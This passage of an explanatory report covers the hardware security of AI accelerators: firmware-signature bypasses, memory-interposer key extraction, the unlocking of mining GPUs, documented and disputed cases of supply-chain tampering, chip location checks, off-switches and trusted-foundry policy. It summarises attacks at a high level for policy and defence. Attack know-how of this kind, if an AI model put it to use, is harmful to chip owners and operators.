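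| Memory error in signed firmware (2026) | Control of the computer that holds the card | CMP 170HX, a mining card with the A100's chip | Newer GPUs have different security processors; a remedy for existing cards is uncertain |

In January 2025 the American server maker Supermicro released a fix for a flaw that let attackers install altered BMC firmware. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the security company Binarly bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that Binarly then bypassed the next round of fixes too. Each time, Supermicro's check relied too heavily on information inside the file it was checking. The mathematics of the signature was sound, but the software didn't ensure that the signature covered all the code the BMC would run.

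Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* rates the two flaws from September 2025 at 7.2 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs high privileges. Those privileges are hard for an outsider to get, but much easier for somebody who sets up the server before delivery. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* adds that an attacker could trick an administrator into installing the altered file. This would give the attacker lasting control of the BMC and access to the main operating system.

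Supermicro needed more than a year and three rounds of patches to fix the problem. Ivanov examined the January 2026 firmware for two boards and concluded that it blocks the known attacks. But Supermicro still signs with the same keys. On one board, some of the new checks run in software that an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass. One of the earlier attacks had worked on that board whether or not the root-of-trust feature was on.

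In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. From this they recovered secret keys, including some that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). A few weeks earlier, researchers had published Battering RAM and WireTap, two similar attacks on the older DDR4 memory.

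An attacker with a stolen key can sign a false attestation report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that researchers forged one with meaningless measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also ran unprotected AI workloads that appeared to pass NVIDIA's attestation, and they didn't need to extract a key from the GPU to do it. The buyer's checking program relies on the main processor to protect it, so a false report from that processor undermines the whole attestation exchange.

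This kind of physical attack matters most to customers who rent servers, since the operator or its staff can open the machine. A company that keeps its own servers in a locked building is much safer, although someone could conceivably steal a processor's key before delivery and use it later. Intel and AMD say they don't promise to prevent such attacks, and neither planned an update. The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, which firmware can't change. A processor that encrypted the same data differently on every write would help, but it would use more memory and run more slowly. The researchers didn't test NVIDIA's Vera processor, so it's unclear whether Vera Rubin racks have the same weakness.

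NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a card sold for cryptocurrency mining, contains the same GA100 chip as the A100, but with most of its computing power and memory turned off. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk given in September 2026, showed how to restore 64 gigabytes of memory and the chip's full computing power. The attack combined a memory error in NVIDIA-signed code with a weak key for test firmware.

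Jon Pry of Arizona State University had published a related result in June, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). Pry's method used only software, and reinstalling the driver did not undo the changes. In November, Kate went further, using a physical fault attack to alter the chip's supposedly permanent fuses (*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, 2026).

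Krohn and Pry didn't need NVIDIA's private signing keys for these attacks because they used firmware that NVIDIA itself had signed. The signature check worked as designed but didn't protect the card. NVIDIA can correct the code in later releases, but that helps existing cards only if they reject the flawed version. Because A100-generation cards have no proper attestation, a buyer also can't easily tell whether a second-hand one has been tampered with in this way.

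King of Computer Media argues that the result casts doubt on the security of the H100 and Blackwell because they also rely on trusted firmware. The concern is reasonable, but nobody in this work attacked either generation. The H100's main security processors use the RISC-V instruction set, whereas the mining card's flaw was in Falcon, an older NVIDIA design. Newer firmware could contain a similar mistake, but somebody would have to find it.

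### What the buyer still has to trust

Anyone who steals NVIDIA's private firmware key can sign altered code that every GPU trusting that key will accept. In 2022 the hacking group LAPSUS$ stole about 1 terabyte of data from NVIDIA, including source code for GPU firmware, according to AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware*. Source code can help an attacker look for flaws, but it doesn't let them sign new firmware. The stolen files also included two expired certificates for signing Windows drivers, which other criminals used to sign malware.

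A 2023 theft from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI included private keys for signing the firmware of dozens of products. Some of the matching public keys were fixed in the machines' hardware, so MSI couldn't simply replace them. Vendors can limit this risk by keeping private keys in tamper-resistant devices and requiring several people to approve each signature, but buyers usually can't check whether a vendor does this.

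**The factory that installs identities.** After testing a chip, the factory can generate an identity secret and load it, or the chip can generate its own. If the factory generates the secret, a dishonest employee could copy it and make a fake chip that passes attestation. With either method, an attacker who controlled the process could obtain certificates for altered chips. Thales, a French security company, sells tamper-resistant equipment for generating the secrets and issuing the certificates. This equipment makes keys harder to copy but can't verify that the chip in the test socket is genuine.

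NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's stolen identity once it learns of the theft. One sign of theft would be the same GPU appearing to respond to attestation checks from two places at once. But NVIDIA could notice this only if it saw both checks and knew where they came from.

Even an outside attestation service may depend on NVIDIA. Intel's verifies Intel processors itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for a verdict. The GPU's internal design is also mostly secret, so Gu and colleagues inferred it from patents and from traffic between the driver and the GPU. They read all of the roughly 4.2 million locations through which a host can reach the H100's control registers. With confidential computing on, 1,042 of them still returned data. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain what those locations are for, since outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

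Signed firmware and attestation both depend on the chip being unaltered. A Trojan in the signature-checking circuit could accept bad firmware and still report the hash of a good version. It could also leak the identity key. Dorschel and colleagues designed cell swaps that could defeat secure boot on a small processor in this way. Attestation doesn't protect against such an attack, because the altered chip produces the report.

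Caliptra's developers scheduled conference sessions for October 2026 on attesting a whole package rather than a single chip, according to the CHIPS Alliance. Attesting the whole package could help reveal a substituted die if each die had its own identity, but not a die that was altered before it received its key.

### Moving firmware signatures to post-quantum algorithms

Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that are hard to solve. Most firmware signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards,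 which rest on different mathematics.

The two companies didn't name the algorithms, so the announcement doesn't show that anyone can forge a firmware signature. If the weaknesses allowed forgery, an attacker could sign altered firmware without stealing a key, and could forge certificates to make a fake GPU pass attestation.

Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They can do much of this through software updates, but updates can't change a chip's first signature check because its code is in read-only memory. If that code supports only RSA or elliptic curves, the owner has to replace the chip or put another trusted device in front of it to check the firmware first. Accelerators that companies buy now may still be running in 2030, so the algorithms in their read-only code already matter.

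Chipmakers can choose between two main kinds of replacement. Hash-based signatures, such as LMS, rely only on the strength of a hash function. The US National Security Agency recommended LMS for firmware in 2022. Its drawback is that each signature uses up a one-time key, and using one twice could allow forgery. A signing key built as a tree of height h can produce

2ʰ signatures

With h = 10, the limit is 1,024 signatures, which is enough for many years of firmware releases if the vendor keeps careful count. ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, has no such limit, but it relies on newer, lattice-based mathematics. At its highest security level, a signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size hardly matters when the firmware is megabytes long, but the code that checks the signature also needs room in read-only memory.

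New signature algorithms can fail too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature that no production system relied on. A chip maker can therefore sign each firmware release with both an old and a new algorithm and have the chip require both signatures. If each algorithm had an independent 5% chance of failing during the chip's life, the chance that both failed would be 0.25%. If the chip accepted either signature, the new one would add no protection, because an attacker could forge whichever was weaker.

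Some hardware is ready for the change. Caliptra 2.1 includes ML-DSA, and Intel (2026) advertises itself as the first processor maker to build post-quantum-ready cryptography into its platforms. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, led by Google, already provides post-quantum secure boot in two Dell Chromebooks. Google planned to put OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site.

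## What known and alleged cases of tampering show

Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories. Governments and criminals have also tampered with real equipment, though the quality of the public evidence varies widely. Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan inserted at a leading-edge foundry.

| Case | Stage attacked | How it became public | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
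| NSA interception of network equipment, by 2010 | Shipping | Leaked NSA documents | Documented |
| Crypto AG cipher machines, 1970 to 2018 | Design | Leaked CIA and German histories | Documented |
| Pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | Manufacture | The pagers exploded | Documented |
| Juniper firewalls, 2012 to 2015 | Firmware source code | Juniper's own code review | Documented |
| Counterfeit Cisco switches, 2019 | Circuit board | They failed after an update | Documented; the motive was profit |
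| iLOBleed server implant, 2021 | Firmware, after delivery | A security company's analysis | Documented |
| Supermicro servers, reports of 2018 and 2021 | Board assembly and firmware | Mostly anonymous sources | Disputed |
| ProASIC3 programmable chip, 2012 | Design | Researchers tested the chip | Hidden access shown; purpose disputed |
| Encryption chips and the NSA, 2013 | Design | Leaked NSA documents | Unclear |
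| Syrian radar "kill switch", 2007 | Design or manufacture | Anonymous sources | Unsupported |
| NVIDIA H20, 2025 | Design | A Chinese regulator's statement | Unsupported |

### Documented cases

In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document from June 2010 that describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets. Its staff took the equipment to a secret site, installed implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. Another leaked document lists firmware implants for Dell and HP servers. Cisco denied helping the agency and later offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses for its most sensitive customers.

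US authorities may have done something similar with AI servers. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that the authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China, including inside servers with NVIDIA chips. A tracker is far less harmful than altered firmware, but anyone who can open a server to hide one could also change its firmware.

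Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company. They had it sell secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, who knew nothing about the operation, and the company denied any wrongdoing. The operation became public in 2020, when journalists obtained internal histories written for the two services. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

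On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded, followed by walkie-talkies the next day. The explosions killed at least 37 people and injured about 3,000, according to Lebanese officials. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a Budapest company had made them under licence. Hungary's government said the Budapest company had no factory in Hungary. Reuters reported that each battery pack hid about 6 grams of explosive and that Hezbollah had passed pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm. In November 2024 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the attack.

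The attackers in Lebanon controlled a supplier, so they did not need to alter a chip. It would be much harder to supply compromised hardware to an AI company that buys directly from NVIDIA and Foxconn. Buyers of second-hand or smuggled accelerators are more exposed.

In December 2015 the American networking company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Someone had changed a constant in the random-number generator in 2012, which let them decrypt customers' private traffic, and later added a hidden password. The altered code went out in Juniper's official releases, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

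Criminals have also defeated secure boot for money. In 2020 the Finnish company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco switches that had stopped working after a software update. One had an extra circuit on its board that bypassed the check for genuine Cisco software. F-Secure found no backdoor, and the forgers probably just wanted the copies to run.

For servers, the clearest public case is iLOBleed, an implant that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described in 2021. It ran in the management controller (HP's equivalent of the BMC) of HP servers and repeatedly erased the servers' disks. It also blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. The attackers probably used old flaws that HP had already fixed, which suggests that they installed the implant after the servers were delivered. CISA's 2025 listing of an AMI flaw confirmed that attackers were still targeting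 BMCs.

In 2022 Kaspersky described CosmicStrand, an implant in the start-up firmware of PC motherboards. An earlier Chinese report on the same malware had suggested that one victim had bought a second-hand motherboard that already contained the implant, but Kaspersky could not confirm this.

### Disputed cases

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added chips about the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro server boards at factories in China. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The article cited 17 sources, nearly all unnamed, and did not present an altered board.

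Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the article's claims in detail, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress. American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware-security expert named in the article, said its account closely resembled theoretical examples he had given the reporter.

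Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in February 2021. In it, Bloomberg also described altered firmware and a compromised Supermicro update site, and reported that the FBI had been investigating for years. Supermicro called the new story a mixture of inaccurate allegations. Facebook had told Bloomberg that in 2015 it learned of malicious manipulation of software related to Supermicro hardware, and that it had used the hardware only in its laboratories. Facebook's statement gives some support to the firmware claims but not to the claim about added chips.

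Such an implant is feasible. In 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed how a small device on a server board could change the BMC's firmware as the BMC read it. But nobody has produced one of the altered boards in eight years, which is hard to explain because a board is far easier to inspect than a chip and many people had a strong reason to look after 2018.

The dispute over the ProASIC3, a programmable chip used in military equipment, is different because the researchers had the chip. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods extracted a secret key from it by measuring its power use. The key gave access to undocumented functions that could disable the chip's protections and let an attacker reprogram it. The researchers called this a backdoor. Microsemi, the American manufacturer, said it was a factory test facility that the company disabled in every chip it shipped.

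Some press reports blamed China, but the paper presented no evidence for this, and other security researchers thought the access was more likely an ordinary debugging feature. Amgain and colleagues describe backdoors in military-grade programmable chips as documented, probably referring to this case. The access did exist, but nobody has shown that anyone added it for espionage.

The leaked NSA documents also mention chips. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that the agency had found ways into some commercial encryption chips, either by getting chipmakers to add backdoors or by using existing flaws. The public documents don't settle which happened. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Jacob Appelbaum, who had worked on the leak as a journalist, reported that one document listed the American chip designer Cavium as a supplier whose processors the agency could exploit. Marvell, which now owns Cavium,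 denied building backdoors for any government. If chipmakers did cooperate, the tampering would have happened at the design stage, not at a factory.

### Claims without evidence, and the H20 dispute

After Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, reports suggested that somebody had disabled Syria's radar through a kill switch in the radar's chips. *IEEE Spectrum* discussed the theory in 2008, citing an unnamed contractor who said that a European chipmaker built such switches. Nobody has presented one of the chips as evidence, and ordinary jamming or a network attack would also explain why the radar failed.

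The dispute most relevant to AI concerns the H20, an accelerator that NVIDIA weakened to comply with US export controls and sold in China. The US government restricted sales in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks and submit documents. The regulator presented no technical evidence, but it pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to have tracking features and said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

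NVIDIA answered that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they had no kill switches or spyware and that building them in would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. A social media account linked to Chinese state television repeated the allegation a few days later. By then, according to Bloomberg, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

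NVIDIA sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Security fears may have reduced sales, but China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the low figure doesn't show that officials believed their own allegation. In September 2025 the same regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

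As of December 2026, the regulator seems to have published no finding against the H20, and no outside researcher is known to have found a backdoor in it. But outsiders can't rule one out, because NVIDIA keeps the circuit design secret.

The regulator had a stronger case about tracking in general. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a chip is in. Customers could choose whether to install it, and it was meant first for Blackwell, a newer generation than the H20. In December 2026 NVIDIA said that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The tool will let the US Commerce Department audit where the chips are. It isn't a hidden backdoor, since NVIDIA announced it openly and customers install it, but its use for US government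 audits will make Chinese suspicion harder to dispel.

### Requiring chips to verify their location

The Chip Security Act is the proposal that worried China's regulator. Its supporters want to stop smuggling, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that it happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", he told senators on 3 December (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

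The most practical technical method uses the speed of light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, as in attestation, and times the signed reply. If the reply takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 750 kilometres from the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore and somebody has moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply will take at least 25 milliseconds. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer.

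A smuggler could extract the chip's key and use it to respond from a computer near the landmark. Researchers have recovered similar keys from Intel's server processors, though not from NVIDIA's GPUs. Leaving the chip disconnected is easier. The authorities then know that it has stopped responding, but not where it went. The method also can't detect a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Malaysia.

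*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, judges this method the most workable if inspectors follow up the leads. It concludes that location checks would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

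Supporters also argue that stopping smugglers would bring large benefits. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, quotes former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggests that better detection could also let the government relax export rules for friendly countries.

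The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. NVIDIA has decided to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers, which suggests that at least a basic form of tracking is feasible.

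The security objection to location checks is that they add software that has to communicate with outside servers, and any mistake in it could give an attacker a way in. If the government also kept a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, an intruder who copied the register would know where to intercept a replacement part or which building to attack.

Lawmakers have responded to some of these concerns. The Senate's 2025 version would have required location verification within 180 days and a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The June 2026 version, offered for the House defence bill as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), dropped that study and gave the Commerce Department a year to write the final rule. It would also accept on-site audits, or regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted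 for.

The June version does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware for location checks, but it does not forbid such requirements either. After further study, the department could order stronger mechanisms, giving priority to reducing cybersecurity risks. The rules would not cover chips in the United States.

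The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. On 8 December congressional leaders released a negotiated defence bill that includes the Act, and both chambers still have to vote on it. This is according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other outlets' reports. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), so the Act will probably pass too. Its final wording may differ from the June version.

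### Off switches built into the circuit

A location check can show the authorities that a chip is missing but can't stop anyone from using it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes accelerators that stop working unless they regularly receive permission. An "off" command would be unreliable because a thief could disconnect the missing chip from the internet.

Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, which work like this:

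1. When the chip powers on, every block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature using a public key built permanently into the circuit, then increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as directing data to the right part of the chip.

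A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Nobody is known to have built an accelerator with these blocks, and no US law requires one. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

The danger to legitimate users is mainly that their chips could stop working. A licence can only grant permission, so a thief with the authoriser's key could unlock stolen chips but could not use it to shut down anyone else's. Destroying every copy of the key would be far worse, because every chip that depended on it would stop once its allowance ran out, possibly permanently. By comparison, a year-long halt to chip production in Taiwan would leave existing accelerators running.

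Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places, requiring several parties to approve licences, and using different keys for different batches of chips. He says licences should last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop work at once. He acknowledges that somebody could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture to misuse the blocks. He proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of chips, which would be slow and expensive for an accelerator.

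Intruders have exploited other built-in controls. In 2004 and 2005, they used dormant police wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In the Juniper case, intruders altered a random-number generator that cryptographers already suspected the NSA had weakened, turning a possible American backdoor into one they could use.

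These precedents are a stronger argument against off switches than against location checks. A flawed location check might reveal where a chip is or add a software weakness that an update can fix. A flaw in an off switch built from thousands of permanent circuits could stop the chip from working, and the owner could not repair it.

### What the lack of a confirmed foundry Trojan means

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice, and this still seems to be true of leading-edge foundries. Amgain and colleagues likewise concede that nobody has observed widespread incidents in AI accelerators. How reassuring this is depends on how likely somebody would have been to find and report tampering.

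Suppose the chance that an attack took place was p before anyone looked for evidence, and that if it took place, the chance of a public report by now was q. If no report has appeared, the chance that it took place falls to

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The table uses a starting chance of 20% for three different attacks. All the values are illustrative.

| Possible attack | Chance of a public report (q) | Chance it took place, given no report |
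|---|---|---|
| Added chips on thousands of server boards | 90% | 2% |
| A Trojan in every chip of a popular GPU | 30% | 15% |
| A Trojan in a few chips meant for one buyer | 2% | Almost 20% |

The lack of a specimen is strong evidence against Bloomberg's account of widespread board implants, but much weaker evidence against a Trojan added at the foundry, because very few people can check a GPU against its design layout.

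People who found a Trojan might also keep quiet. An intelligence service might prefer to watch the attacker or learn to use the Trojan for its own purposes. A company would have to consider its share price. Supermicro's fell about 40% on the day of Bloomberg's first report. US-listed companies must disclose a material cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, but the attorney general can allow a delay for national security.

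The documented cases also show how long tampering can stay secret. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for 50 years, although suspicions appeared in the press in the 1990s. Customers' inspections did not expose that operation, the NSA's interceptions or the pager plot. The interceptions became public through a leak, and the pager plot became public when Israel set off the explosives.

But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the leaks that revealed the NSA's methods could have revealed a foundry Trojan too. They described interception, firmware implants and possible help from chip designers, all of which are cheaper and easier to aim at a particular target. The leaks are fairly good evidence about American methods up to 2013, but much weaker evidence about China's methods, or about anyone's since AI accelerators became so valuable.

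Two incidents at TSMC suggest that malware and insiders can get past its defences. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry malware spread from a newly installed machine to production machines in its factories, and TSMC initially estimated the loss at about 3% of that quarter's revenue. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers who had worked at TSMC with offences involving secrets of its 2-nanometre process, allegedly taken by insiders and among the company's best-protected information. There is no evidence that anyone altered a chip in either case.

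Chip designers could make the lack of reports more informative. If NVIDIA published how many finished dies it compares with their layouts each year, how much of each die it examines, and how often its inspectors catch changes planted as a test, outsiders could estimate q instead of guessing it.

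## Whether trusted factories and tracked parts protect chips

People who want chipmaking in the United States often expect it to reduce tampering as well as the risk of a blockade. The US Defense Department has used two approaches over two decades of trying to secure its own chips. One is to vet a factory's staff and procedures and then trust what it makes. The other is to assume that any factory could be compromised and demand evidence about each part. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a paper from a defence-industry association, discusses the second approach under the names "zero trust" and "quantifiable assurance" and calls both controversial.

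### The Trusted Foundry programme

In 2004 the Defense Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme, with IBM as the only supplier of leading-edge chips. "Trusted" meant that officials had assessed the integrity of the people and processes that made a chip, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress from its audit office. Suppliers needed security clearances for their sites and staff.

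The programme later accredited firms that design, package and test chips. By August 2014 it had 64 suppliers, but only IBM offered the newest technology the department needed, which was the main reason the others got little work. Accreditation let firms bid for contracts but didn't guarantee them any.

In 2015 IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was the government of the United Arab Emirates, and the trusted-factory contract went with them. A trusted factory therefore had to be vetted and in the United States, but it could have a foreign owner. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes more advanced than 12 nanometres. The US Defense Department gave it another ten-year contract in 2023, for chips of 12 nanometres and larger, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). NVIDIA had used a 12-nanometre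 process for its V100 accelerator in 2017.

Accounts differ on how far behind the programme already was. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) put its most advanced process at 32 nanometres, while *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (National Academies, 2024) gives 90 nanometres for about 2018. TSMC started 7-nanometre production in 2018, so even on Merritt's figure the programme was about four generations behind.

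The main reason was that the military buys few chips. The National Academies report that developing a chip for consumer electronics can cost up to $1 billion. Spread over 10,000 military chips, that would be $100,000 per chip, and over 100,000 chips it would be $10,000. Foundries that improve their processes by producing at high volume also have little reason to build a production line for such a small customer.

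Mak also found that the department's strategy dealt with malicious changes and leaked secrets, but not with the danger of relying on one supplier. The department's efforts to prevent tampering had made its supply easier to interrupt.

Nobody has publicly reported a Trojan in either a trusted chip or one from a leading-edge commercial foundry, so the programme's record is little evidence of whether vetting prevents them. Blessing adds that the department often waived the rules to save money or time. The rules also did not cover an ordinary NVIDIA GPU, because the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.44* (2012), as amended in 2018, required trusted suppliers only for chips custom-made for a military use.

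### The turn to measured assurance

In its defence act for 2020, Congress told the Department of Defense to set security standards by January 2021 for the chips it buys. The department missed the deadline, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Report No. DODIG-2022-084*, which also found that the NSA could not expand its capacity as quickly as the department's plans required. In June 2025, the department's *DoDI 5200.50* made "evidence-based assurance" part of its policy. This lets a weapons programme consider a chip's security features, test results and suppliers, instead of relying only on the factory's accreditation.

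This approach gives the military access to newer chips, and it doesn't depend on every cleared employee staying honest. The National Academies support it and describe a long delay under the older rules. Engineers designed a jam-resistant GPS system quickly, then spent years working through the rules to justify using American facilities.

However, the evidence depends on reliable tests, and no known public study has compared a whole 3-nanometre chip with its layout. Blessing found no public document that defines how much evidence is enough, and senior officials can still waive the requirements. The department has also kept accreditation. Rambus reports that under the NSA's 2026 guidance, programmes that commission custom chips must still use accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver.

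### Intel's Secure Enclave

The department is also trying again to get a trusted source of leading-edge chips. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make such chips for the government in the United States, including design, fabrication and advanced packaging. In August 2025 the government converted $3.2 billion of Secure Enclave money into part of its stake in Intel, which said it would still meet its obligations under the programme.

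In July 2026 Intel announced the end of RAMP-C, an earlier programme that paid for test chips on its 18A process, and said participants could move to Secure Enclave for high-volume production. Intel named no customers and gave no volumes, possibly because the work is sensitive.

Secure Enclave could repeat the Trusted Foundry's main problem, because it depends on one company's commercial success. Blessing warns that the department has no good plan if Intel drops 18A. Intel's foundry business earned $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $293 million from outside customers, and made an operating loss of $2.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*.

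The programme has done little for AI companies so far. NVIDIA took part in RAMP-C and bought $5 billion of Intel shares, but it has not committed to having Intel manufacture its chips.

### What a factory at home changes

A domestic fab makes some attacks harder. American authorities can investigate its staff, inspect the site and prosecute offenders. A foreign government would find it harder to order the company to cooperate or to threaten employees' families. But a fab doesn't get these benefits in full just by being in Arizona. Security clearances, for example, come from accreditation, which a commercial fab may not have.

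Several routes stay open even at an accredited fab:

- **Insiders.** Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files. Vetting lowers the chance of recruiting a bad employee but can't rule it out.
- **Design blocks and tools.** Designers buy circuit blocks and software from several countries. A flaw that someone adds there is already in the layout when it reaches the fab.
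- **Masks.** TSMC makes most of its masks in Taiwan, and an altered mask would work just as well in Phoenix.
- **Memory.** Most HBM comes from South Korea.
- **Packaging.** Until the Arizona packaging plants open, leading-edge dies made there go to Taiwan to be joined to their memory.

If each of six stages (design, bought-in design blocks, fabrication, memory, packaging and server assembly) had an independent 1% chance of tampering, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. If moving fabrication to the home country halved the risk at that stage, the total would fall only to 5.4%. In reality the stages are not equally risky, and the benefit would be larger if the foundry were by far the most dangerous.

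In a June 2025 paper for NIST, Rekhi and colleagues propose a way to compare the stages of the supply chain. They start with the attacker's aim, find the stages where the attack is possible, and then ask how much worse it gets when people at different stages work together. They rank a dishonest designer above a dishonest manufacturer for inserting Trojans, partly because a manufacturer has to add circuitry to the layout, which makes the Trojan easier to find. But a manufacturer can also insert a Trojan by swapping cells or changing the doping, neither of which adds circuitry, so they may underrate the threat from manufacturers.

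The ranking also depends on the attacker's aim. Rekhi and colleagues consider a manufacturer a strong attacker even when it works alone to steal a design protected by logic locking, because it has seen many companies' designs. The attack is stronger if a user supplies a working chip. They leave the choice of which stage to secure to a case-by-case comparison of costs and benefits.

Keeping every stage of chip production within one secure company exposes the chips to fewer outsiders, but it could make collusion easier. The company's designers, process engineers and testers may know each other and answer to the same managers. Having a separate company test the chips would provide an independent check.

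### Tampering at packaging and test

Once a wafer of Blackwell GPUs has left Arizona for packaging and testing in Taiwan, it is too late to add a Trojan to the compute dies, but a packager could still change what surrounds them.

| Change | What the attacker gains | How a buyer or designer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden circuit in the interposer or a bridge | Access to data passing between processor and memory | Infrared or X-ray images, compared with the package design |
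| Altered memory stack | Access to the model's weights | Imaging a sample; comparing stacks from two suppliers |
| Used or rejected die sold as new | Money; the chip may fail early | Reading the die's built-in number and checking the foundry's records |
| Skipped tests reported as passes | Lower costs, or a way to let bad chips through | Secretly including chips known to be faulty |
| Good packages reported as scrap | Working GPUs to sell illegally | Counting dies and demanding the scrap back |

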